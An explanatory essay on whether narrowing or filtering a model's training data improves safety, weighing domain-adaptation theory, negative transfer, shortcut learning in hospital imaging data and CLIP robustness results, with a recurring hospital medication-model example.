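# Narrowing training data for safety and its cost in generalization

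## What does it mean to narrow a training distribution, and why might it make a model safer?

Narrowing a training distribution means restricting the data from which a model learns. A developer can confine the data to the field where people will use the model, or can take a broad collection and remove the parts that look dangerous. One motive is efficiency, since a specialised model can be smaller, and another is safety. A model trained without instructions for making a nerve agent may be unable to supply them, and a model trained on a single field may be easier to check. Most language-model developers instead collect as wide a range of text as they can, because data about one subject often helps a model learn another. Narrowing the data risks losing some of that benefit.

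Suppose a hospital wants a model that answers its staff's questions about medication, such as the highest daily dose of paracetamol for a frail adult, or whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen. The model will be a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs score better on a set of examples. The training distribution is the range of data those examples come from and the share of each kind of data in it. The shares matter because a model will learn quite different things from a collection where one page in a million is about drugs and a collection where half the pages are, even if both cover the same subjects.

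Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns from a large dataset, mostly by predicting the next piece of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with a shorter round of training, for instance on a few thousand medication questions answered by pharmacists.

The target domain is the kind of input the developer wants the model to handle in use. In the hospital's case, that means medication questions as doctors and nurses actually type them. Training data from anywhere else is outside data (called source data in the theory literature), which includes novels, football reports, computer code and even a veterinary manual. The developer has to decide where the target domain ends. For example, a question about a toddler who has drunk bleach is arguably not about medication, but a nurse will ask it.

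Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. If a model answers nurses' questions at a hospital, its inputs could shift when the hospital opens a children's ward, when a new drug comes on the market, or when nurses start dictating their questions and the speech software gets the drug names wrong. The model's answers may then get worse even though the model itself has not changed.

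### Four ways to narrow a model

In domain-only training, the developer trains a model from scratch using only data from the target domain. The hospital's model would learn from drug reference books, pharmacology papers and past questions with their answers. This is unusual for language models. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) note in *On the creation of narrow AI* that specialised models today are typically fine-tuned general models, although a self-driving car's model doesn't need to be trained on a large collection of text.

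In data filtering, the developer instead keeps the broad dataset and removes chosen material before training. The forget domain is the subject the model should not learn, and the retain domain is everything it should still learn. If the forget domain is the making of nerve agents, the retain domain includes nearly all of medicine. The two are closely related, because nerve agents block the same enzyme as donepezil, a common drug for Alzheimer's disease. A filtered model is still a general model with a gap in its knowledge, so it has little in common with a specialist model trained only on text about drugs, though people call both narrow.

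A developer can also leave pretraining broad and restrict only the fine-tuning data or tasks. The hospital would fine-tune a general model on medication questions alone. Such a model may keep to medication in ordinary use and still hold most of what it learned before. Its propensity, what it tends to do, can therefore be narrower than its capability, what it is able to do. Narrow fine-tuning probably acts mainly on propensity.

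The remaining option is to train a general model in full and cut it down afterwards. Pruning deletes components, such as individual neurons, whose removal makes little difference to performance in the target domain. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the large model's outputs on inputs that the developer picks. Even if those inputs are all medication questions, the student's training data still reflects the large model's broad training, because the large model produced the answers.

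Domain-only training and filtering both aim to keep unwanted material from affecting the weights, while restricted fine-tuning and cutting down start from a model that has already learned it. This difference could affect tamper resistance, the amount of further training needed to restore an ability that a safeguard removed. Presumably, an ability the model never acquired is harder to restore than a suppressed one, but this needs to be tested by trying to restore it.

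### Why less data might mean less danger

There are at least four reasons to expect a narrower model to be safer. They don't stand or fall together.

The most direct reason a narrower training distribution might make a model safer is that the model may lack dangerous knowledge. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it does not have. Nor can it pass that information to other systems, however they encode their messages. This control appeals to developers because it works at the boundary of the system. They can choose the training data without understanding the model's weights, which nobody understands very well.

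A model can still get information that is absent from its training data. A user can paste it into the question, or the model may have a search tool. The model may also work it out from related facts, and a good hospital model will know a lot of related chemistry. Drexler describes a familiar worst-case assumption that a superintelligent system could infer extensive knowledge of the world from minimal information. Present filtering doesn't have to defeat such a system, but less capable models can also infer some of what was removed, and they get better at this as their reasoning improves. The argument also covers only harms that depend on rare knowledge, which giving someone a fatal dose of an ordinary painkiller does not.

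A narrow model may also make fewer errors from spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose a broad web dataset contains many bodybuilding forums where people discuss a hormone at several times its medical dose. A model trained on this dataset might associate the hormone with the larger dose, while a model trained only on the hospital's reference books would not.

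Narrowing removes some spurious correlations, but it can also preserve others that broader data would correct. Methotrexate, for example, treats rheumatoid arthritis at a low weekly dose and some cancers at doses many times higher. If the hospital's records come mostly from its cancer ward, a model trained only on those records could associate the drug with the high dose, and it would have no outside data to correct the mistake. Whether narrowing does more to remove spurious correlations or to preserve them depends on the data, so on its face this is the least secure of the four arguments.

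Testing is a stronger reason to expect a narrow model to be safer. The hospital can list the drugs it stocks, the interactions that matter and the kinds of patient it treats, and can check the model against a fair part of that list. No such list exists for a model that people may ask about anything. Drexler argues that stable products with a specific purpose are suited to extensive testing before release, and that developers can test a component on its own without wondering whether a larger system, with goals of its own, has an incentive to deceive them. Michaud and colleagues add that the computations inside a narrow network may be easier to understand. But users can still type anything into a narrow model, and a clean test result covers only the target domain.

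The last argument is that a narrow model lacks the skills to act autonomously. To operate for long without human help, a system would need to plan, write software, obtain money, persuade people and recover when things go wrong. A model that knows only drug doses can do none of this, so it is unlikely to escape anyone's control. Michaud and colleagues also mention this possibility, as the more imaginative of their reasons for wanting narrow systems. Drexler develops the argument most fully in his report.

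### Services and tools instead of a general agent

Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the then-dominant picture of advanced AI, in which development ends in a single self-improving agent that pursues goals in the world. He calls such an agent artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People value AI for the tasks it performs, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and no single task requires every competence. A growing economy does need the ability to produce new services as people ask for them, but Drexler treats that ability as one more service, which the automation of AI research will gradually supply. The collection of services can then perform any task, even though no single component can perform them all. He argues that competition for efficiency also removes abilities that a task does not require, so components under that pressure will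 have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

This argument supports narrow tasks more clearly than narrow training data. Drexler says that tight bounds on knowledge could restrict what a system can do, and he lists "knowledge metering" and "focused curricula" among the available controls. But his favourite example is machine translation, a bounded task that turns one string of text into another. Systems do it better the more they know about history, chemistry and human motives. He also expects developers to draw soft borders between fields, since a module that translates chemistry textbooks benefits from training on mathematics texts. By the same reasoning, the hospital could use a model trained on the whole web, as long as it only answers questions. The autonomy argument then depends on limiting what the model may do, and restricting its training data is only one way to do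 that, perhaps not the best.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, makes a more recent case for tools in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines narrow AI as a system that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks, and that needs retraining for new ones. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he calls anything useful that avoids the full combination "Tool AI". In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he counts the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a tool because it is capable but narrow. His definition also allows general systems that only answer questions, so narrowness is one of several ways a developer might keep a system manageable. He acknowledges that tools can still hurt people, and that narrow systems may have weaknesses in unusual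 cases because they are narrow. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode that the Future of Life Institute released in May 2026, he argued for purpose-built tools under human control, with legal liability and limits on access.

The main objection to narrowing is that general systems are more useful, so they will displace narrow ones whatever the safety case. Michaud and colleagues begin by observing that the most competent system in any particular field is now a general one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online answer from If Anyone Builds It, says that companies try to make their models act as agents because it makes business sense and users want it. It also claims that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like, even if its engineers wanted a docile tool.

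In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025), of the research organisation RAND, estimates the size of the incentive by modelling the years from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme scenarios. In "Tool World" AI only assists people, and in "Agent World" it can replace workers and researchers. Agent World's economy grew faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6), and by 2045 it was between three and nearly four times as large as Tool World's, depending on which of Sytsma's summary figures is used. These figures are best read as an upper estimate of the incentive. The model assumes that someone has solved the safety problem and that the transition costs little, and it ties growth in Tool World to the human population, which accounts for much of the gap. The two worlds also differ in both autonomy and breadth, so the figures don't show how much of the gain would come from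 breadth.

Drexler replies that the temptation to build an agent is weaker than it looks, because there is little to gain from one if a collection of services can already do everything it would do. But he thinks somebody will probably build AGI "unless actively prevented", since many people want to build it for its own sake and advanced services would make it easier. Aguirre proposes that governments prevent it with hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for systems that combine all three dangerous properties, with a safe harbour for more limited ones.

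For the hospital, the objection weakens only some of the safety arguments. If its narrow model makes fewer dosing errors, or if the pharmacists can test it properly, its patients benefit no matter what other people build. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model, however, protects the public much less if anyone the model refuses can ask an unfiltered model of equal ability the same question. The autonomy argument has the same weakness, since one harmless model does not stop a capable agent from running elsewhere.

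### What narrowing may cost

Whether the hospital should want the narrow model even for its own use depends on what it gives up, and the most obvious risk is weaker performance in the target domain. Answering a medication question takes grammar, arithmetic, unit conversion and basic knowledge of how kidneys work, and a model may learn much of this from text that never mentions a drug. Researchers call it transfer when outside data improves performance in the target domain and negative transfer when it worsens performance, in which case narrowing would help.

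A narrow model may also handle unfamiliar inputs worse. The model trained only on adult cases will still answer when asked about a child, and it may sound just as confident. Tests on familiar questions will not reveal this problem.

The third possible drawback is poorer judgement about the removed material. Developers filter dangerous text out of pretraining so that the model cannot help with, for example, a poisoning. But a model that has read nothing about poisoning may also fail to notice when a series of odd questions about a relative's heart tablets suggests one.

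## When does data from outside the target domain help, and when does it hurt?

Outside data gives a model more examples to learn from, but some of the patterns it learns from them may be wrong for the target domain. Whether leaving this data out makes the model worse depends on how much target data the developer has and how different the outside data is. Learning theorists have derived a formula for this trade-off in a simple case. The formula is a good guide to which factors matter, but experiments on medical data suggest that it leaves out one common way outside data does harm.

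The theory comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which covers models that answer yes or no. For example, suppose the hospital wants a model that reads a prescription and decides whether the dose is too high. The target domain is the hospital's own prescriptions, nearly all of them for adults. The hospital could also train on a large set of prescriptions from a children's hospital, where pharmacists have already marked each dose as safe or too high.

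### How wrong can a model trained on outside data be?

Suppose first that the hospital has no marked prescriptions of its own and trains the model only on the children's. It can measure the outside error, the share of children's prescriptions that the model gets wrong, but it wants to know the target error, the share of adults' prescriptions that the model will get wrong.

Ben-David and colleagues connect the two errors through the best joint rule, which they call the ideal joint hypothesis. A rule is a way of turning prescriptions into answers, and a given type of model can learn only some rules. The best joint rule is the learnable one whose error rates in the two domains have the smallest sum. Nobody has to find this rule, because the argument only requires that it exists.

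When the trained model gets an adult's prescription wrong, the best joint rule either gets it wrong too or disagrees with the model. The model's target error is therefore at most the joint rule's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree about adults.

That rate of disagreement may be higher for adults than for children, but only by a limited amount. Any two rules that the model could learn may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the limit is the largest such gap across all pairs of rules. This gap is half of what the theory calls the divergence between the domains.

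Finally, when two yes-or-no rules disagree about a child's prescription, one of them must be wrong. They can't disagree about children more often than their two outside errors added together. Combining these steps gives the bound:

target error ≤ outside error + ½ × divergence + λ

The last term, λ (lambda), is the joint rule's error in the two domains added together.

The hospital can estimate the divergence without labeling any prescriptions. It trains a second model to tell whether a prescription came from the adult or the children's hospital, and the more often this model is right, the larger the estimated divergence. Ben-David and colleagues use this approximation because the exact divergence is too hard to compute. Because the estimate comes from a limited sample, the bound also includes a margin for error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

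The divergence compares the inputs in the two domains, while λ depends on whether one rule can give the right answers in both. Suppose a model for human medicine is also trained on veterinary records. A 500 mg tablet of paracetamol is an ordinary dose for an adult but dangerous for a cat. If the veterinary records leave out the species, no rule can be right about both, so λ is large and the outside data may mislead the model even if the two sets of records look alike. If the records do state the species, λ may be close to zero.

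λ is the term the hospital can't check, because estimating it takes labeled target examples. Ben-David and colleagues observe that a developer with enough of those would not need the outside data. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) therefore warn in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that making two domains look alike may not be enough if no single rule works well in both. They also list several proofs that learning can be impossible without labeled target data, even when the correct answers follow the same rule in both domains.

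### How much weight should outside data get?

Most developers have at least some target data. Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider training that minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

α × (error on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on outside examples)

When α is 1, the model trains only on target data, and when α is 0, it ignores the target data. If the developer pools all the data and weights each example equally, α is the target data's share of the total.

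The best α depends on the number of examples of each kind, the model's complexity, d, and the total divergence, A. The theory measures complexity by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that the model can label yes or no in every possible combination. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line that divides points on a sheet of paper. A line can split three suitably placed points in every possible way, but no set of four, so its VC dimension is 3. The total divergence is the sum of the sampling allowance, λ and half the divergence.

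With t target examples and s outside examples, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the part of the guaranteed error that depends on α is:

2√d × √(α²/t + (1 − α)²/s) + 2(1 − α)A

The first part is the error from learning on a limited sample, which falls when the weight is spread over many examples. The second part is the error from training on data outside the target domain, which is zero when α is 1.

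The best α is therefore exactly 1 once there are at least d/A² target examples. At that point, the sampling error from using target data alone is small enough that moving any weight to the outside data adds more error than it removes. More outside data doesn't change this, because a larger sample doesn't make the outside domain any closer to the target.

Ben-David and colleagues calculate the threshold with d = 1,601 and a divergence of A = 0.715, values they chose to match an experiment on product reviews. The threshold is d/A², or about 3,130 target examples. A developer with more than this would do better to ignore outside data, even an infinite amount of it. Halving A would quadruple the threshold to about 12,500.

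Below the threshold, outside data deserves some weight. If N stands for the threshold d/A², the best weight is:

α = t/(t + s) × [1 + s/√(N(t + s) − ts)]

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 marked prescriptions of its own and 10,000 from the children's hospital, with the same d and A. The formula gives an α of about 0.27. The adult prescriptions are only a eleventh of the data but should get over a quarter of the weight, so each one counts nearly four times as much as a child's. With a million children's prescriptions, α would fall to about 0.02, yet each adult prescription would count about 23 times as much as a child's. (The paper also describes a second threshold, under which a small amount of outside data isn't worth using. Its own formula doesn't produce one, because below d/A² the best α is under 1 however little outside data there is.)

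Ben-David and colleagues ran a modest test of the theory on Amazon product reviews. They trained simple models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using only the frequencies of 1,600 common words and word pairs. Clothing reviews were the target domain, and the outside data came from reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. One rule probably works reasonably well for all these products, since people praise them in similar terms, so λ was probably small.

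Error was higher when the outside data came from more distant products, and the best α rose as the number of clothing reviews grew. The α that minimised the formula also gave low error in practice, which supports using the formula to choose weights, at least for simple models and small λ. Language models trained on only one field are a harder test of the threshold idea.

### Why a little outside data can help when a lot hurts

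The mixing rule assumes that the developer knows which examples came from outside the target domain. In a large web dataset, often nobody knows, and every example gets equal weight in training. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* that the same outside data can then help in small amounts and hurt in large ones.

In the simplest example from De Silva and colleagues, two classes of points lie on a line, and a model puts a cut-off halfway between the two class averages. The outside data is the same but shifted slightly to one side. With 100 target points and a shift of 1.6 units, the error on the target was lowest with 28 outside points. A few outside points make the estimate of the cut-off more stable, because random errors average out. As more are added, they also move the cut-off towards the best place for the outside data, so the error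 on the target falls and then rises. De Silva and colleagues compared the true error with the Ben-David bound in this example and found that the bound does not capture this pattern.

The same thing happened in neural networks. One network learned to tell birds from cats, with rotated pictures of birds and cats as the outside data. Adding slightly rotated pictures lowered the error, and adding more lowered it further. But when the pictures were rotated by 60 or 135 degrees, using twenty outside pictures per target picture gave a higher error than using a smaller number. However, when the target was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adding pictures from another collection, ImageNet, kept lowering the error, though more slowly than extra target pictures would have.

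Developers who test a small sample of a new dataset to decide whether to leave it out may see a benefit that reverses once they add the rest. De Silva and colleagues avoided this harm by weighting target and outside examples separately, as in the mixing rule, and the error then kept falling as outside data grew. When they treated the origin of each example as unknown, they tried the usual remedies of randomly altering the training images, tuning the training settings, and pretraining followed by fine-tuning, but these didn't prevent the harm.

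The dip also became shallower or vanished as target data grew. This fits the threshold idea, since a model with plenty of target data has little to gain from other data. De Silva and colleagues add that reaching that point can take a large amount of target data when the problem has a lot of unavoidable error.

### What counts as negative transfer?

The results so far depend on how the model learns as well as on the data, and a definition of negative transfer should reflect that. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supply one. Let L be a particular learning method, S the outside data and T the target data. Negative transfer occurs when

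target error of L(S, T) > target error of L(∅, T)

where ∅ means that the method receives no outside data. The difference between the two errors is the negative transfer gap.

The comparison has to use the same method with and without the outside data. If a developer compared a crude method that used outside data with the best available method that did not, the data could get blamed for the crude method's failings. Because the effect depends on the method, no dataset is harmful in itself. The rotated pictures caused negative transfer when De Silva and colleagues pooled them, but a method that weights them properly could still benefit.

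Wang and colleagues trace negative transfer to differences between the domains, both in the inputs and in the right answers. In their extreme case, the outside inputs look exactly like the target inputs but are paired with random answers. There is nothing to learn from such data, and using it will almost certainly do harm.

Having more labeled target data can either raise or lower the risk that outside data hurts the model. With no labeled target data, the model has so little to learn from that almost any related data improves it. With a lot, even slightly different data can make it worse. But a good method can also use the target data to identify which parts of the outside data to trust, which makes harm less likely. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) also lists data quality as a cause of harm. Noisy or badly labeled outside data can hurt even when it comes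 from a similar domain.

The hospital can apply this definition by training the same model twice, with and without the children's prescriptions, and comparing the errors on held-out adult prescriptions. The result is an average over all of those prescriptions, so it can hide a serious failure on a few of them.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of hidden failure in models that read chest X-rays. They used four public datasets from different hospitals, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. For each of nine yes-or-no labels, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and the absence of any finding, they trained a model on one hospital's images, then trained the same kind of model on those images plus a second hospital's. Four hospitals, three possible partners for each and nine labels make 108 comparisons.

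They tested both models on new images from both hospitals and scored them by worst-group accuracy. They divided the test images into four groups, patients with and without the condition at each hospital, and took the lowest accuracy among the four. A model therefore scores well only if it does well in every group. Ordinary accuracy can be high even when a model misses every case of a disease. If 3% of patients have pneumonia, a model that never reports pneumonia is right 97% of the time.

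Compton and colleagues found that adding images from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included that hospital's patients and the added images made the training data more like the test data. Some of the benefit in the other comparisons came from having more images. When the researchers cut the combined data down to the size of the single hospital's, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

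Their explanation is a spurious correlation between hospital and diagnosis that appears only when the two datasets are combined. About 6.8% of the images from one hospital show pneumonia, against 1.3% from the other. In the combined data, an image from the first hospital is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from the second, so a model that can recognise the hospital can use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

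Models can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. Compton and colleagues examined the numbers that models trained to detect disease compute just before giving an answer. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from those numbers almost perfectly, even for hospitals whose images were not used to train the model, but it could identify the disease from the same numbers only 70 to 80% of the time. A network trained to identify the hospital from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

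The shortcut gives the right answer for ill patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the hospital with less, and the wrong answer for everyone else. If the models were using it, accuracy should have risen for the first set of patients and fallen for the rest, as it did in 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy dropped. Relying on real signs of disease would not produce this pattern, so it is fairly strong evidence that the models used the shortcut.

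Adding a hospital to the training data nearly always helped with an enlarged heart and usually hurt with pneumonia, although the rates of both conditions differ widely between hospitals. Pneumonia is harder to see, so the shortcut may improve a model's predictions more for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart. The models also performed poorly, with a median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia of 0.16, which means that they typically misclassified about five in six patients in that group. A better model might rely less on the hospital's signature.

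Compton and colleagues tried to remedy this by balancing the datasets, removing healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital's data had hurt, but it beat training on one hospital alone in only 33.

Balancing can fail for two reasons. First, it discards images, which is probably why it also made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped. Second, even when both hospitals have equal rates of disease, knowing which hospital an image came from can still help with the diagnosis, so the model may still rely on it. Suppose a hazy patch on an X-ray can come from either disease or an old scanner, and only one hospital has old scanners. A doctor who sees the haze and then learns that the scanner was old will think disease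 less likely. In theory, this problem arises when the image reveals the hospital imperfectly. Consistent with that, balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), where the hospital was hardest to identify from the model's internal representation.

The Ben-David bound would not have predicted these failures. Adding the second hospital brought the training data closer to the test data, which should have improved the guarantee. The bound also concerns average error, and an earlier study that Compton and colleagues cite found that combining data from two hospitals improved average accuracy. That result can be consistent with these failures, because a shortcut that works for most patients raises average accuracy while failing a minority.

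### Can a developer tell which data to add?

A hospital that has used all its own records can only get more from elsewhere, which also changes the make-up of its data. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) named this problem in *The Data Addition Dilemma*. They studied models that predict whether intensive-care patients at twelve American hospitals will die. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

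Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. To predict whether added records would help or hurt, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its confidence as a measure of distance. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence in a similar way. At one hospital, a model trained only on local records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding records from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826, although both additions made the dataset larger.

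Distance was still a weak predictor of how much a model's AUC changed when the model moved from one hospital to another. The correlation was −0.30, so distance accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not correlate significantly with that change. The effect of adding other hospitals' data also depended on the type of model. For one hospital, a small neural network improved slightly even when data from the three furthest hospitals was added, while simpler models did better with data from the closest ones.

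*Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that outline structures in medical images. The models performed best at the stages where the added images differed less from the original ones.

Even this weak guide fails for particular groups of patients. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, measured accuracy by ethnic group on the same collection of intensive-care records. At one hospital, adding data from any other source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Choosing sources with more patients from a group did not reliably help that group, and neither did choosing sources whose patients from that group were most similar to the hospital's own.

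Accuracy did track the gap between the share of a group that the model predicted would have the outcome and the share that had it. If few patients in a group die and the added records come from places where many do, the model will predict too many deaths. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, since if the share of patients predicted to die is 10 percentage points too high, at least 10% of the predictions must be wrong. The relationship is still useful because developers can easily look up death rates before combining data, and can adjust predictions afterwards to match the true rates. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining that adjustment with a careful choice of data.

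Disease rates in the target and outside data differ most when every outside case has the disease. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, began with breast X-rays from a Canadian screening programme, in which only 149 of 5,997 examinations were suspicious. To give the model more examples of cancer, they added abnormal cases from two public collections. The AUC on the Canadian images fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both.

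A separate test identified each image's source dataset almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998). Because every added image was abnormal, an origin outside Canada perfectly predicted abnormality during training, but this cue was useless afterwards. The training method may have made this worse because it fixed the number of abnormal images in each batch, so the far more numerous outside cases would have displaced local ones. The study is therefore good evidence against adding cases of only one kind, but weak evidence against outside data in general.

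The evidence is mixed on whether combining several outside sources teaches a model to ignore the quirks of each. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained networks to detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina. The average AUC was 0.913 on new images from the same dataset and 0.702 on images from a different one. Training on two datasets and testing on a third gave 0.695, which was no improvement. Shifting the colours of every image towards a common reference raised the cross-dataset AUC from 0.702 to 0.755. Two datasets may be too few for a model to learn that colour doesn't matter.

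By contrast, *OSF* (2026), a study of general-purpose models for sleep recordings, found that pretraining on several groups of patients consistently beat pretraining on the same amount of data from one group when the models were tested on a group that neither had seen. One possible reason is that such pretraining usually involves no diagnoses, so a model may still learn to recognise where a recording came from but can't yet link that source to a disease rate. If so, using many sources is safer in pretraining than in labelled data, and the hospital should worry more about the make-up of its fine-tuning data.

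### How far does the theory reach?

The Ben-David result gives an upper limit on error and shows how to keep that limit low. Past the threshold of d/A² target examples, outside data can no longer lower the limit, but it may still improve the model. This is because the divergence term is based on the worst pair of rules the model could learn, including rules that training would never produce.

The bound is often too loose to be informative. In the example with 1,000 adult and 10,000 children's prescriptions, the part that depends on α is about 2.5 with target data alone, 2.1 with every example counted equally and 1.9 at the best weight, but an error rate can't be higher than 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiment had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, and they rely on the shape of the curve instead.

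The theory also takes the type of model as fixed. A more flexible model has a larger d, which raises the threshold, but it is also better at telling the two domains apart, which raises A and lowers the threshold. Redko and colleagues show that the same two sets of data can have very different divergences for a simple and a flexible classifier. The second effect is limited because half the divergence can never exceed 1. If λ and the sampling allowance are small, the threshold can't fall much below d, however different the domains are. Under the formula, a network with a d in the billions should nearly always be trained on some outside data. This matches what developers of large language models do, but the bound is too loose to be taken as the reason their approach works.

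Divergence also can't explain the chest X-ray results. Adding a hospital's data helped in more than half of the comparisons and hurt in the rest, but the estimated divergence would be close to its maximum for every pair of hospitals, because simple classifiers could tell their X-rays apart almost perfectly. Disease rates and the difficulty of the diagnosis explained more of the difference.

Language models fit the theory's assumptions even less well. The original bound applies to yes-or-no answers. Redko and colleagues describe extensions to numerical predictions and other ways of scoring errors, but the best-known extension requires a score that has a fixed maximum and obeys the triangle inequality, which the first step of the derivation relies on. The usual score for predicting the next piece of text has no maximum and doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Developers also tend to train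 on outside data first and target data afterwards, and the mixing rule doesn't describe training in stages.

For safety, the theory's most important limitation is that it counts only errors inside the target domain. Knowledge of how to make a nerve agent has no effect on the bound unless it changes the answers to ordinary prescriptions, so the formula can't show whether removing that knowledge does more good than harm. The formula also doesn't account for inputs that the developer didn't plan for. If the hospital had 4,000 marked adult prescriptions, the best choice under the formula, with the numbers above, would be to discard all the children's data. The resulting model would have the best available guarantee for adults but no guarantee for children. Work on image models suggests that broad training data may be worth keeping for such cases even when it doesn't help in the target domain.

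## How do narrowly trained models behave on unfamiliar inputs?

A narrowly trained model usually makes more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs than a broadly trained one, and it often gives no sign that anything is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on image models, because researchers can control which kinds of picture a model trains on. Broad data helped in these experiments mostly because it left fewer inputs unfamiliar to the model.

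### How do researchers measure robustness?

The simplest test compares a model's accuracy on examples that resemble its training data with its accuracy on shifted examples, which differ from that data in some way. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Some shifted test sets show the same kinds of object in sketches or paintings, or photographed from odd angles. Another, ImageNetV2, is a second attempt to collect the same sort of photographs in the same way. Most models trained on ImageNet still lose about 12 percentage points on it, while people do equally well on both sets.

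The size of the drop can mislead, because models with higher familiar accuracy usually have higher shifted accuracy too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore introduced effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what familiar accuracy predicts. A researcher tests many ordinary models and fits a curve, β, that predicts shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy. For a new model:

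effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(familiar accuracy)

Suppose models that get 80% of adult prescriptions right typically get 60% of children's right. A new model that scores 80% on adults and 70% on children has an effective robustness of 10 percentage points. A model that scores 90% on adults and the same 70% on children would have none if other models with 90% on adults typically reach 70% on children too.

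Effective robustness doesn't measure whether a model is good enough to use. A model that guesses at random loses no accuracy under a distribution shift, so a developer can raise effective robustness by making a model worse.

Among the more accurate models that Taori and colleagues tested, those with positive effective robustness had mostly trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. But some models trained on extra data had no effective robustness, so the amount of data alone could not explain it.

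### Why was CLIP so robust?

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images to match each image with its caption. Without further training, CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Its accuracy was only 6 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of data, its distribution, the captions, the wording of the class descriptions, and the training objective. Earlier work had ruled out the amount of data, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness.

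To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Neither was more robust than other ImageNet models. They then trained a model, with almost no use of language, on 15 million Flickr photographs that do make CLIP robust. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same photographs. Changing the class descriptions or the training objective didn't explain the robustness either, leaving the training distribution as the remaining explanation.

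This is a good argument by elimination, but it doesn't show which feature of the distribution matters. Varied photographs might teach a model what dogs look like in general, so that it can recognise a drawing of one. If so, a narrow dataset could still produce a robust model if it were varied enough. But the model might instead recognise drawings because the web data contains a lot of drawings of dogs, in which case no number of photographs would make up for leaving them out.

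Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these explanations. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained a classifier on most of them. They used it to extract 57 million photographs from about 200 million web images. They trained separate CLIP models from scratch on the photographs alone, on a random web sample of the same size, and on a mixture, and tested each model on photographs and renditions.

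| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Training on photographs alone cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The same model was slightly more accurate on photographs than the other two, so a developer who tested only on photographs would have chosen it. Adding more photographs didn't solve the problem, since at every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images, the photograph-only model had about 40% of the broad model's accuracy on most of the rendition tests.

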